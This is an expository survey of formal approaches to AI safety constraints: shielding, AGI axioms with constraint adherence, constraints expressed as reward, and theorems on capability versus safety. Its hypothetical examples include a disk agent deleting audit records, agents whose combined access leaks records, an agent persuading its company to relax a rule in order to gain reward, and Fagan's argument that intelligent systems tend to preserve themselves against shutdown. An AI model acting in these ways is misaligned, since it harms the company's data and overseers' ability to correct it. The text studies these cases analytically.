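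Experiments with shields suggest that training behind a gate can make an agent worse at keeping rules by itself. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned to play a game against an enemy snake. Some trained with a shield and some without, and then all played without one. The agent trained without a shield outperformed every agent trained with one and was better at avoiding violations. This was so even when the shielded agents lost 100 points in training for each blocked action. One possible explanation is that the penalty is for a move that could lead to a crash later, and an agent may learn less from that than from the move that causes the crash.

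Similarly, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that agents rely too heavily on a shield, which causes problems if it is suddenly switched off. The agents remember some good decisions but still have to learn to avoid some unsafe actions. The paper suggests applying the shield less and less often, so that the agent sometimes experiences the bad results of its choices. That may be acceptable in a game, but it requires real violations during training, which a strict constraint would forbid.

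### Majumdar's definition of AGI

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds thresholds for both success and rule-keeping into a formal definition of artificial general intelligence. The definition is a yes-or-no statement about an agent A:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Whether A is AGI depends on the four items after the bar. T is a family of tasks, each with an environment and a way to score what happens in it. The distribution μ gives the probability that each task comes up. Π measures performance, normally as the expected score. B is a budget that limits computing power, memory, training examples, time and the use of tools. The same agent can meet the definition for one choice of these items and fail it for another, so Majumdar regards "A is AGI" as meaningless until someone specifies them.

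Universal intelligence depends in a similar way on its reference machine, but Majumdar's definition makes the choice explicit.

An agent must satisfy nine axioms:

- **Breadth (G1):** The agent reaches a set standard on most tasks drawn from μ.
- **Adaptivity (G2):** It reaches a set standard on most tasks after limited practice.
- **Transfer (G3):** Experience with earlier tasks raises its average performance on new ones.
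- **Compositionality (G4):** If it can do two tasks separately, it can usually do them combined, without an explosion in the resources it needs.
- **Robustness (G5):** Permitted changes to a task, such as rewording it, rarely cost much performance.
- **Autonomy (A1):** It can turn most high-level goals into finished tasks without reprogramming.
- **Tool use (A2):** Access to tools raises its average performance.
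- **Calibration (A3):** Its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- **Constraint adherence (A4):** It rarely breaks the constraints.

Majumdar calls A1 to A4 "extension axioms" but makes them compulsory, so a system that often broke the constraints would not count as AGI, even if it excelled at everything else.

Axiom A4 has two clauses. Let V_C be 1 if the agent violates any constraint in a set C during a task, and 0 otherwise. The violation clause limits how often this happens:

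P(V_C = 1) ≤ δ_C

The joint clause requires the agent to succeed and keep the constraints on the same tasks:

P(Π ≥ θ_br and V_C = 0) ≥ 1 − δ_br − δ_C

The probabilities are over tasks drawn from μ, and δ_C is the tolerated rate of violations. The other two numbers come from the breadth axiom, P(Π ≥ θ_br) ≥ 1 − δ_br, which allows the agent to fall short of the standard θ_br on at most a share δ_br of tasks.

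Majumdar's purpose is to rule out agents that perform well by systematically violating constraints. The joint clause looks like the part that does this, but it adds nothing to the other requirements. An agent misses a clean success only if it falls short of the standard or violates a constraint. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Therefore

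P(Π < θ_br or V_C = 1) ≤ P(Π < θ_br) + P(V_C = 1) ≤ δ_br + δ_C

The probability of a clean success is then at least 1 − δ_br − δ_C, as the joint clause requires. Any agent that meets the breadth axiom and the violation clause therefore also meets the joint clause.

Agent R shows that the joint clause is a weak requirement. Suppose the tasks are the ten server jobs, all equally likely, with δ_br = 0.1 and δ_C = 0.4. R finishes 90% of jobs and breaks the rule in 40%, so it just meets the breadth axiom and the violation clause. The joint clause requires clean successes on 50% of jobs, and R has exactly 50%. In practice δ_C would be set lower, but then the violation clause would exclude R even without the joint clause. A stricter joint clause could add a requirement of its own by counting any success with a violation as a failure and requiring clean successes on a share 1 − δ_br of tasks, which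 is 90% here.

Majumdar also requires δ_C to be greater than zero, so an agent can occasionally break constraints and still meet the definition. However, δ_C can be set arbitrarily small.

### Severity, combinations and changes in the tasks

The indicator V_C records only whether a violation occurred. Deleting one duplicate record makes it 1, and so does wiping the company's entire archive. With a tolerance of 1%, an agent may violate the constraints in 10,000 out of a million tasks, and all 10,000 could be catastrophes. After the first violation in a task, further violations in that task don't count against the agent, because V_C is already 1.

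*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) describes a more graded approach for agents that plan physical tasks. Each dangerous action adds a whole number of points to a danger total if the condition that makes it dangerous holds. Dropping a cup might add one point and leaving a gas tap open might add fifty. The agent reaches its goal only if the final total is within a limit. Because the scheme also allows actions that reduce danger, such as cleaning up a spill, an agent could put people in serious danger halfway through a job and still pass by removing the danger before the end. The DESPITE tests, which use this scheme, set both the starting total and the limit to zero, so any danger counts as a failure.

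Majumdar's definition could account for severity by using several sets of constraints, each with its own tolerance. It might allow minor slips in 1% of tasks and catastrophes in one task in a million. To be 95% confident that the catastrophe rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million independent tasks without a catastrophe.

The compositionality axiom requires an agent to be able to combine tasks it can do separately, but A4 requires it to follow the rules only on tasks drawn from μ. If μ contains few combinations, an agent could meet every axiom and still break the constraints on most combined tasks. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. For example, one agent may be able to read confidential audit records but not send them anywhere, while another can send email outside the company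 but not read the records. Together they can leak the records, and testing each agent against its own threshold would not reveal this.

Because A4 depends on μ, an agent can also stop meeting it without changing. Suppose an agent deletes audit records only when a disk is almost full, which happens in 0.5% of jobs. With a tolerance of 1%, the agent passes, but it fails if a busy season raises that share to 2%. An attacker who learned about the weakness could fill the disks to trigger the deletions.

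Majumdar proves a general result of this kind for the breadth axiom. If an agent fails even one task, some other distribution makes that task so common that the agent no longer counts as AGI. The proof moves a share of probability larger than δ_br onto the failed task, so it doesn't support Majumdar's description of the necessary change as arbitrarily small. An agent well within its tolerance can still qualify after smaller changes. In practice, a claim that an agent is safe should still specify the tasks and resources to which it applies. Majumdar also proves that no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether the agent meets the definition.

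### Safety from the physics of intelligence

In all of these definitions, the constraints come from outside, and someone has to choose them. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, tries instead to derive safety principles from a definition of intelligence. The definition is

χ = W_causal / I_irr

W_causal is the physical work an agent causes in its environment, beyond what would have happened if the agent had been passive. I_irr is the amount of information the agent processes irreversibly, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Processing is irreversible when it merges states that used to be distinct, as when a computer resets a memory cell. Landauer's principle in physics states that each such erasure requires a minimum amount of energy. Fagan extends this principle from heat to other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum.

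Intelligence in this sense is a kind of efficiency. Fagan simulated two devices, one made of oscillators and one digital, that had to identify a signal's frequency. Both were perfectly accurate, but the oscillators scored roughly a thousand times higher on this measure because they erased far less information.

Fagan's account of safety also relies on the conjecture that when strong differences in temperature, concentration or some other quantity drive a system, structures that reduce those differences faster tend to prevail. Fagan suggests that intelligence is one such structure, and that intelligent systems "organise and accelerate" this dissipation.

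Fagan argues from the definition that an agent lowers its own intelligence by damaging the internal structure it needs for its work. Suppose an agent does 100 units of work and irreversibly processes 50 nats, so χ = 2. If it damages its memory and has to rebuild 20 bits, it must irreversibly process at least another 20 × ln 2 ≈ 14 nats, and χ falls to about 1.6. Given this and the conjecture, Fagan expects intelligent systems to be strongly biased toward preserving themselves, even if nobody programs them to survive.

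The arithmetic is right as long as the amount of work stays the same. But it counts only damage to the agent's own structure, so it leaves out the company's loss if the disk agent deletes audit records while keeping its own memory in perfect order. A bias toward self-preservation could even make the agent less safe for others, for example if the company wanted to shut it down or erase part of its memory. Fagan recognises part of this problem. Systems that damage themselves limit their own power, and Fagan considers highly intelligent systems that preserve themselves indefinitely to be the harder safety cases.

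The numerator has a problem too, because W_causal includes destructive effects. An agent that burns down a warehouse by flipping one switch causes enormous physical change with very little information processing, so it would score extremely well. Fagan also offers a version of the measure that counts only work toward a specified goal. That version may exclude the fire, but only if whoever specifies the goal rules it out.

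Fagan's other argument concerns cooperation, and it uses a companion measure:

κ = W_causal / I_rev

I_rev is the information that a system processes while keeping it recoverable. Fagan calls κ "consciousness" but treats it as a physical quantity, separate from any claim about experience. Two systems are symbiotic if working together raises the κ of at least one and lowers the κ of neither. Fagan claims that symbiosis increases the pair's intelligence over long periods, and concludes that AI safety should aim for symbiotic relations between people and machines.

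The proof assumes that symbiotic systems need less irreversible processing, but this doesn't follow from the definition of symbiosis. Suppose each of two systems does 100 units of work alone, with I_rev = 50 and I_irr = 50. Together, each still does 100 units, but I_rev falls to 25 and I_irr rises to 60. Then κ doubles from 2 to 4 for both, so they are symbiotic, while χ falls from 2 to about 1.7. A higher κ also doesn't mean that someone is better off. A company that lost half its archive and kept doing the same work might have a higher κ, because it would have less information to maintain.

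Fagan proposes direct limits on what a system can do to its surroundings, with one cap on the rate at which it causes physical work and another on the rate at which it processes information irreversibly. These caps do not follow from the definition. Fagan adds them because even a modestly efficient system could do great damage by consuming more and more resources. Someone would still have to choose the numbers, as with any other constraint. The caps might stop a system from taking over a power grid, but an agent could delete a few audit records under almost any cap because doing so uses so little energy.

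## Whether a constraint can be expressed as reward

All the scores in the previous section combine success with rule-keeping, and somebody has to decide how. That decision might be unnecessary if people could rewrite every constraint as reward. An agent that broke a rule would then receive less reward, and a measure of expected reward, such as universal intelligence, could cover safety without any additions.

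The claim that a constraint can always be expressed as reward follows from the reward hypothesis, which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. The hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals this is true of, and limits on average cost are among the exceptions.

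### From preferences to rewards

Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences between gambles. A gamble is a list of possible histories with a probability for each, and a history is everything the agent observes and does in a run. The preferences may belong to the agent or to a designer who sees things the agent doesn't, so they could belong to a company that sets rules for its agents.

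In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms for rational preferences:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
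- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

They proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when one can assign every history a numerical utility so that the preferred gamble always has the higher expected utility.

These four axioms already guarantee a reward of some kind, because a designer can set the reward at each step to the change in the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on the whole history, and most reinforcement learning methods assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

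To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single event, such as compressing a file, and let t·A be A with t placed in front. The axiom requires t to scale the strength of any preference between A and B by the same factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. One can express this without numbers for strength by requiring indifference between these two gambles:

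t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B

t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

If γ(t) = 1, a fair coin decides which of two histories t delays, and the person doesn't mind which one is delayed, even if one is much better than the other.

Let u be the utility, with u = 0 for the empty history. The two gambles have equal expected utility, so u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A). If B is the empty history, this becomes

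u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

where r(t) is the utility of t alone. This is a discounted sum of rewards, since it adds what t pays now to the discounted value of what follows. The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a reward r and a discount γ of this kind exist.

### Rules that depend on the past

Some ordinary rules break the fifth axiom. Suppose the company forbids the disk agent to compress the audit records until a backup exists. Without a backup, the company prefers waiting to compressing. If the agent makes a backup before either action, the company prefers compressing. Adding the backup step reverses the preference, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do.

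Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, discuss an earlier result of this type. In 2021, Abel, Ho and others divided policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and asked whether there is always a Markov reward that gives the acceptable ones a higher value. They found cases where there isn't one. Suppose an agent visits two servers in turn, each with a copy of the same records, and has to delete exactly one copy. The reward at the second server must favour keeping the copy if the agent deleted the first one, and deleting it otherwise. A Markov reward can't do this, because it depends only on the current server and action.

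A rule about order can be expressed as reward if whoever calculates the reward has a record of the relevant past. The description of the situation can include that record. For example, the description of the second server can include a note of what happened at the first. The same method works for running totals, such as an electric car's battery gauge, which summarises all the energy the car has used so far.

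### How a limit on average cost breaks the axioms

No amount of memory fixes the problem with a limit on expected cost, the kind of constraint in a constrained Markov decision process. Suppose the company allows an average loss of at most one audit record per run and, within that limit, wants as much free space as possible. Five plans are available:

| Plan | Gigabytes freed | Records lost on average |
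|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 6 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |
| V | 10 | 1 |
| W | 0 | 2 |

The company prefers Y to X because X exceeds the limit. Now suppose a fair coin determines whether the agent carries out the chosen plan or Z, the idle plan. On average, the mixture of X and Z frees 5 gigabytes and loses one record, which is within the limit. The mixture of Y and Z frees only 3 gigabytes. The company now prefers the mixture that contains X, which violates independence because it preferred Y to X.

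Continuity fails too. The company prefers V to Y, and Y to W. A mixture of V with probability p and W otherwise loses 2 − p records on average, which exceeds the limit unless p is 1. Every mixture with p below 1 is therefore worse than Y, and V alone is better, so no mixture is exactly as good as Y.

Bowling and colleagues use examples with the same structure, but their continuity example mistakenly treats a history as infeasible when their independence example requires it to be feasible. Replacing that history with one that actually exceeds the limit fixes the argument.

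Any ranking by expected utility must satisfy independence and continuity, so no reward can reproduce the company's ranking of these gambles, even if the reward depends on the whole history. But this test is demanding, and a designer may only need a reward that leads the agent to the right policy in one environment, regardless of how that reward ranks other gambles.

### Bans on actions

A plain ban on actions is easy to handle because the designer can remove the forbidden actions, as in shielding. Szepesvári (2020) points out in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that the hard part is then designing the filter that removes them.

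A penalty can also enforce a ban. In universal intelligence, the total reward in an environment never exceeds 1, so a penalty slightly above 1 for each use of a forbidden action is enough, provided that the agent can tell which actions are forbidden and always has a permitted alternative. Each forbidden action is certain to incur the penalty, and the agent can't collect enough reward to offset it. The same penalty works in every environment, which is convenient because universal intelligence sums over all of them.

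### A price for each violation

One could try to treat the limit on lost records in the same way, by subtracting a price λ for each record. The quantity to maximise is then

gigabytes freed − λ × records lost

Mathematicians call λ a Lagrange multiplier. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) mentions that it is usually interpreted as a price.

Suppose the agent can choose only X, Y or a random mixture of the two. The best policy within the limit is to choose each half the time, which frees 8 gigabytes and loses one record on average. If the reward subtracts λ for each lost record, X is worth 10 − 2λ and Y is worth 6. When λ is below 2, the agent always chooses X and loses two records per run. When λ is above 2, it always chooses Y and frees 2 gigabytes less than the limit allows. When λ is 2, X, Y and every mixture are worth 6, so choosing each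 half the time is optimal, but so is always choosing X, which breaks the limit.

Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier solves the problem. A finite problem with discounting and a single reward always has an optimal policy that never randomises. If the best policy under the constraint has to randomise, a fixed reward can at most make it tie with other policies. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy.

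A penalty for lost records can do better if it changes over time. If it rises after the agent loses too many records and falls after the agent loses fewer than the limit allows, the agent will alternate between X and Y and lose about one record per run. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the current penalty to the description of the situation, and prove that an agent that acts on this description while the penalty keeps adjusting draws its actions from the optimal policy. Szepesvári has a related training method in which the penalty has to adjust faster than the policy. In a simple simulation where the policy adjusted faster than the penalty, the policy kept swinging between its two extremes.

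Different environments also need different penalties per lost record, which is a problem for a measure of intelligence. Suppose that in a second environment the reckless plan frees 20 gigabytes instead of 10 and still loses two records, while Y is unchanged. The two plans are then equally good at λ = 7, since 20 − 14 = 6. If the penalty stays at 2, the agent always chooses the reckless plan and loses twice as many records as the rule allows. If the penalty is 7 in both environments, the agent is too cautious in the first. A measure that sums over all computable environments would need a separate penalty for each, and finding each penalty would require solving that environment's constrained problem.

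Rare disasters cause similar trouble even if the rule allows no violations. Suppose an action earns one extra point but has a one in a thousand chance of wiping the archive. A penalty of 500 points for wiping it lowers the expected reward by only half a point, so the agent takes the risk. A penalty above 1,000 points would stop it, but if the chance were one in a million, the penalty would have to be above a million. *SARC* (2026) gives a two-state example of this failure and argues that rules set by regulators often have the same structure, with a real gain now and a small chance of a violation. Very large penalties also make the reward signal numerically hard to work with.

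*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that a finite penalty can be enough to keep the best policy within a limit on expected cost, but the required size depends on the values in the problem. To be used in universal intelligence, each penalty would also have to fit on a scale from 0 to 1. A penalty of 1,000 times the value of a job would then leave a gap of only about 0.001 between an agent that finishes the job and one that does nothing, so success in that environment would hardly affect the total.

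An infinite penalty removes the need to decide how large the penalty should be. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a 2022 method by Sootla and others in which the agent tracks a cost budget and receives a reward of minus infinity once it exceeds the budget. This suits constraints that must hold with probability 1. But an agent with a one in a million chance of exceeding the budget has the same expected reward, minus infinity, as one that is sure to exceed it.

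### Whether a limit on averages is a sensible rule

One could also reply that the rule is at fault. It seems odd for the company to forbid X and then permit it because a coin might have told the agent to do nothing.

An example published by Moshe Haviv in 1996, which Chong and colleagues analyse, illustrates the same complaint for decisions over time. The agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. At the start, it moves to one of two places with equal probability. In the first, it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever it does. In the second, it chooses between a safer option that earns $10 per step and a riskier one that earns $20 but involves bad states 10% of the time. If the agent had started in the second place, it could have taken the $20, since 10% is within the limit. But because it could have gone to the first place, it has to take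 the $10, even though it didn't go there. Otherwise, its overall average would be half of 20% plus half of 10%, which is 15%.

Chong and colleagues answer that the agent has already used part of its allowance, and that the limit when it makes the choice is really 5%. With that limit, the agent's decision is optimal again. But they doubt this would satisfy Haviv, and accept that the adjusted limit can be unreasonably loose in situations that were unlikely to arise. They conclude that constraints should apply only to things the agent can control.

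The averaging can also work in the agent's favour. In an example by Szepesvári, a move that looks forbidden earns 1 point of reward but loses 1 point on the constraint, and the constraint total must average at least zero. The agent can also start in a place where it gains 1 point on both without doing anything. If it never starts there, it can never make the move. If it starts there a quarter of the time, it can make the move on a third of the other occasions, and if it starts there half the time, it can make the move on all of them.

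*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) proposes a stricter limit that removes much of this oddity. After every possible history, the expected future cost has to stay within a limit set for the current situation. If a coin lands heads and the disk agent therefore works, the two records it would lose under X exceed the limit, whatever would have happened on tails. In one of the paper's examples, a robot enters a narrow passage near people. Its collision risk should be acceptable from that moment on, not just low on average since it was switched on.

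The stricter limit makes good policies harder to compute. The best policy may need to remember how the agent reached its present situation, and even approximating the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. Gan and Mandal found an efficient algorithm for policies with memory, which comes close to the best reward and exceeds each limit only slightly. The limit still averages over future chance events, including the agent's own coin tosses. An agent choosing between X and Y could therefore still do best by tossing a coin, and a fixed penalty could not single out that policy.

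The objection to averages is persuasive when an agent's single worst run matters, but weaker when small losses add up over many runs. Gan and Mandal mention online services, whose operators set "error budgets" and may stop releasing new software when a budget runs out. An operator can reasonably want such a budget, so at least some limits on totals are sensible goals.

### Two numbers instead of one

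People who want a strict safety rule may be happy to give up continuity, since that axiom rules out infinitely bad outcomes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* uses lexicographic objectives that put safety strictly first, building on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. Hausner showed that expected utility can still represent preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, if each utility is a list of numbers and the lists are ranked lexicographically.

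Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list is. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* adds an axiom called Safety First, under which two numbers are enough. The axiom assumes an unsafe outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. The first number is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, and the second is the expected reward from safe outcomes. Unlike a reward of minus infinity, this pair distinguishes a one in a million risk from a certain disaster.

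Keeping independence has practical advantages. A finite problem with discounting, where past events don't change preferences about the future, always has a policy that is optimal from every starting point and needs no randomness or memory. A constrained Markov decision process may not have such a policy.

As in the safety-first ranking of agents, the drawback is that no gain in reward can make up for even a slightly higher risk. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, cases where no trade-off is acceptable may be uncommon in practice. A simpler single reward may also be enough for the task when the environment is known and fixed.

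### Whether goals have to satisfy the axioms

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call the reward hypothesis their third dogma, though they add that it hardly deserves the name. They want researchers to abandon the other two, which are focusing on environments at the expense of agents and treating learning as finding a solution and then stopping. They recommend only more care with the reward hypothesis. Using a Markov reward forces the goal to satisfy all five axioms, so they recommend asking whether that is appropriate.

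Abel and colleagues' main example concerns completeness, the requirement that any two outcomes be comparable. Happiness and justice may not be, and it is unclear how to measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. A single reward needs a common scale for every such pair, so they suggest staying open to other ways of describing goals, including constraints and logical formulas.

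Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. Two quite different reward functions can express the same preferences, and some preferences cannot be expressed as Markov reward. But Abel and Ho also point out that reward has been popular for reasons that have little to do with how much it can express, such as how well it works with standard algorithms for planning and learning. A designer might therefore reasonably train an agent with reward and judge it by a separate constraint.

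In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that living things violate two of the axioms, completeness and independence. They say completeness fails for the ultimate goal of survival and reproduction, because evolution produces organisms in different niches that nobody can rank, such as grass and grasshoppers. They say independence fails for everyday goals such as keeping warm, because these act as minimum conditions rather than quantities to maximise. For example, an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget" might do best by foraging half the time, but no single reward can make that the only optimal behaviour.

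The argument about completeness seems weak, because a grasshopper or a designer could have a preference between two possible histories even though nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers. The argument about independence is better, but it depends on the survival budget being a limit on average risk. A reward of 1 for staying alive and 0 for dying satisfies independence, and it describes an animal that only wants the best chance of survival. Hamidi and Deacon accept that having several needs is no obstacle, since a fixed formula can combine them into one number.

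### Which constraints fit into a single number

A limit on the probability of a violation has the same problem as a limit on average cost. If a run has a cost of 1 when the agent loses more than ten records and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of losing more than ten. Under a 1% limit, a plan with a 2% chance of losing that many becomes permissible if the agent flips a coin to decide whether to follow the plan or idle, because the overall chance falls to 1%.

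A rule that something must never happen falls between a ban on actions and a limit on averages. A finite environment has only finitely many policies without memory or randomness, so a large enough penalty makes the agent minimise the risk before it considers anything else. But no finite penalty is large enough for every environment, because the risks can be arbitrarily small.

| Constraint | Does one reward express it? | What it requires |
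|---|---|---|
| Ban on actions | Yes | Removing the actions, or a penalty larger than all the reward available |
| Required order of actions | Yes | A record of the relevant past |
| An outcome must never happen | In one finite environment | A penalty large enough for that environment, or a second number that takes priority |
| Limit on expected cost | Not in general | A separate constraint, or a price that keeps adjusting |
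| Limit on the probability of a violation | Not in general | A separate constraint, or a price that keeps adjusting |

Even if a ban can be expressed as reward, universal intelligence does not already include it, because someone would have to add a penalty for breaking it to every environment in the sum.

A governed constraint is also difficult to express as reward because the authority can change it, while the Markov Reward Theorem is about fixed preferences. The designer could make the reward depend on whichever rule is in force. But suppose the disk agent can free 6 gigabytes when it has to keep records for seven years, and 10 when it has to keep them for five. An agent that maximises this reward would gain 4 gigabytes by persuading the company to shorten the period.

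## Proofs that full capability and full safety can conflict

A company could write its rules clearly into a definition of intelligence and still find that no agent satisfies the definition, or that nobody can tell which agents do. Four theorems seem to show something like this. How much they matter to the company depends on their definitions of "capable" and "safe", which are sometimes far from what the company would mean.

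### A question that a truthful system cannot answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. They consider systems that either solve a problem or answer "don't know", and they use these definitions:

- **Safe:** The system never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know" as often as it likes.
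- **Trusted:** People assume that the system is safe.
- **AGI:** The system has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their simplest proof uses a program G that asks the system, A, whether G always stops. If A answers "yes", G runs forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once. The argument then has four steps:

1. If A answered "yes", G would run forever and the answer would be false. A safe system therefore never answers "yes".
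2. Since A doesn't answer "yes", G stops.
3. Anyone who trusts A can follow the first two steps, and so has a proof that G always stops.
4. A can't give this answer itself. It fails on a problem that a human can solve, so it isn't an AGI.

This version assumes that A always finishes and makes no random choices, but the full proof needs neither assumption. Trust matters because the human's proof starts from the premise that A is safe. Retraining A to handle G doesn't help, because another program causes the same problem for the retrained system.

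The problem remains even if the system may be somewhat inaccurate. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider randomized systems, whose chance of answering "halts" only has to be within 0.25 of the program's real chance of halting. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with at least 99% probability, but on which the system always abstains.

The definition of safety doesn't match ordinary usage. Under it, an agent that deletes the audit records and reports the deletion accurately is safe, while an agent that keeps every record but miscounts them is not. The definition of AGI is also much stricter than most. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard, and such an adult can fail to solve a puzzle. The definition of trust is closer to ordinary usage, though people usually trust a system only to some degree and for some purposes.

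Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result may not apply to practical interpretations of these words. In a later version of the paper, they replaced "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", terms that describe the theorem better.

People fail this kind of test too. Suppose someone asks a truthful woman, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so she has to say that she doesn't know. A friend who trusts her can work out that she won't answer "no", but this hardly shows that the friend is more intelligent, since the friend couldn't truthfully answer "yes" or "no" either if asked the same question.

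The later version also covers systems that check whether other programs ever do something harmful. If such a system is accurate and trusted, and always finishes without doing anything harmful itself, there is a program that it can't classify but a human can. This notion of safety is closer to the ordinary one. However, the system can answer "don't know" without breaking any rule, and a joint definition that lets an agent miss a few problems could count it as both capable and safe.

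### Learning by trying everything

The disk agent can safely learn what compression does by trying it, but if it tries deleting the only copy of the archive, it learns that this was a mistake only after the data can't be recovered. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent guaranteed to learn the best behaviour in every environment can't avoid such experiments.

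They call this guarantee strong asymptotic optimality. Let h be the history so far, V\*(h) the highest expected future reward that any policy could obtain from there, and V(h) what the agent's own policy obtains. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the values are scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward forever. The guarantee is that

V\*(h) − V(h) → 0 as time goes on

with probability 1 in every computable environment. Both values start from the agent's present position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal if nothing could do better from inside the trap. The guarantee is therefore fairly modest, since it ignores everything the agent lost on the way.

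The theorem also assumes that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1 (the "No Heaven Assumption"). Under these conditions, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a computable plan of fixed length would have at least a fixed chance ε of causing it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer harm itself.

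The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent tries a certain plan only nine times, although the situation for it keeps recurring.
2. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the tenth attempt, and then pays the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes a tenth attempt, so it can't tell the two environments apart and behaves the same way in both.
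4. In the second environment, it keeps passing up a value of 1 for something clearly lower. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal, which contradicts the guarantee.

The agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often in every recurring situation. If one of these plans has at least an ε chance of causing the event each time, the chance that the event hasn't happened after n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1%, this bound is below 1% after 500 attempts. A similar theorem holds for agents that only have to close the gap on average over time.

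The theorem puts no limit on when the disaster happens, and it could be billions of steps away. The theorem also applies to any event, and for some events the company would be happy with the second alternative. If the event is "the agent wipes the archive" and a gate blocks every attempt, the event is inaccessible. The agent can then be asymptotically optimal without ever wiping the archive. But a gate that fails on one attempt in a million doesn't give this protection, because the agent would keep trying.

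The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, the agent with the highest universal intelligence, because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version that chooses between two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent gives up, even though the action might start giving rewards later. An agent can therefore have the highest universal intelligence without trying everything.

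Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so that it can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues think this assumption may have misled researchers who design agents for dangerous environments. They review several kinds of safer exploration:

- giving the agent an objective that penalises risk
- letting it copy an expert or ask for help
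- letting it explore in a simulation
- restricting it to actions from which it can probably return

They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's next actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs. With ordinary discounting, the probability that it hands over control falls to zero, and Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

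Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where about a fifth of the squares held permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

Mentee is safe only while exploring, and only if its mentor is safe. It could still wipe the archive while acting on its own mistaken beliefs. A mentor who avoids a dangerous action may not teach Mentee why, so the untested action may look attractive to Mentee later.

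### Safe agents that are unsafe together

Neither of these theorems considers what happens when several agents work together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* describes each agent by its set of capabilities, and adds rules by which some capabilities make others possible. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), contains everything one can reach from A by applying the rules repeatedly. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe when

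cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

which means that nothing forbidden is within reach.

The smallest example of the problem has three capabilities and one rule. In the earlier case of the leaked audit records, u₁ is reading the records, u₂ is sending email outside the company, and f is leaking the records. The rule is

{u₁, u₂} → f

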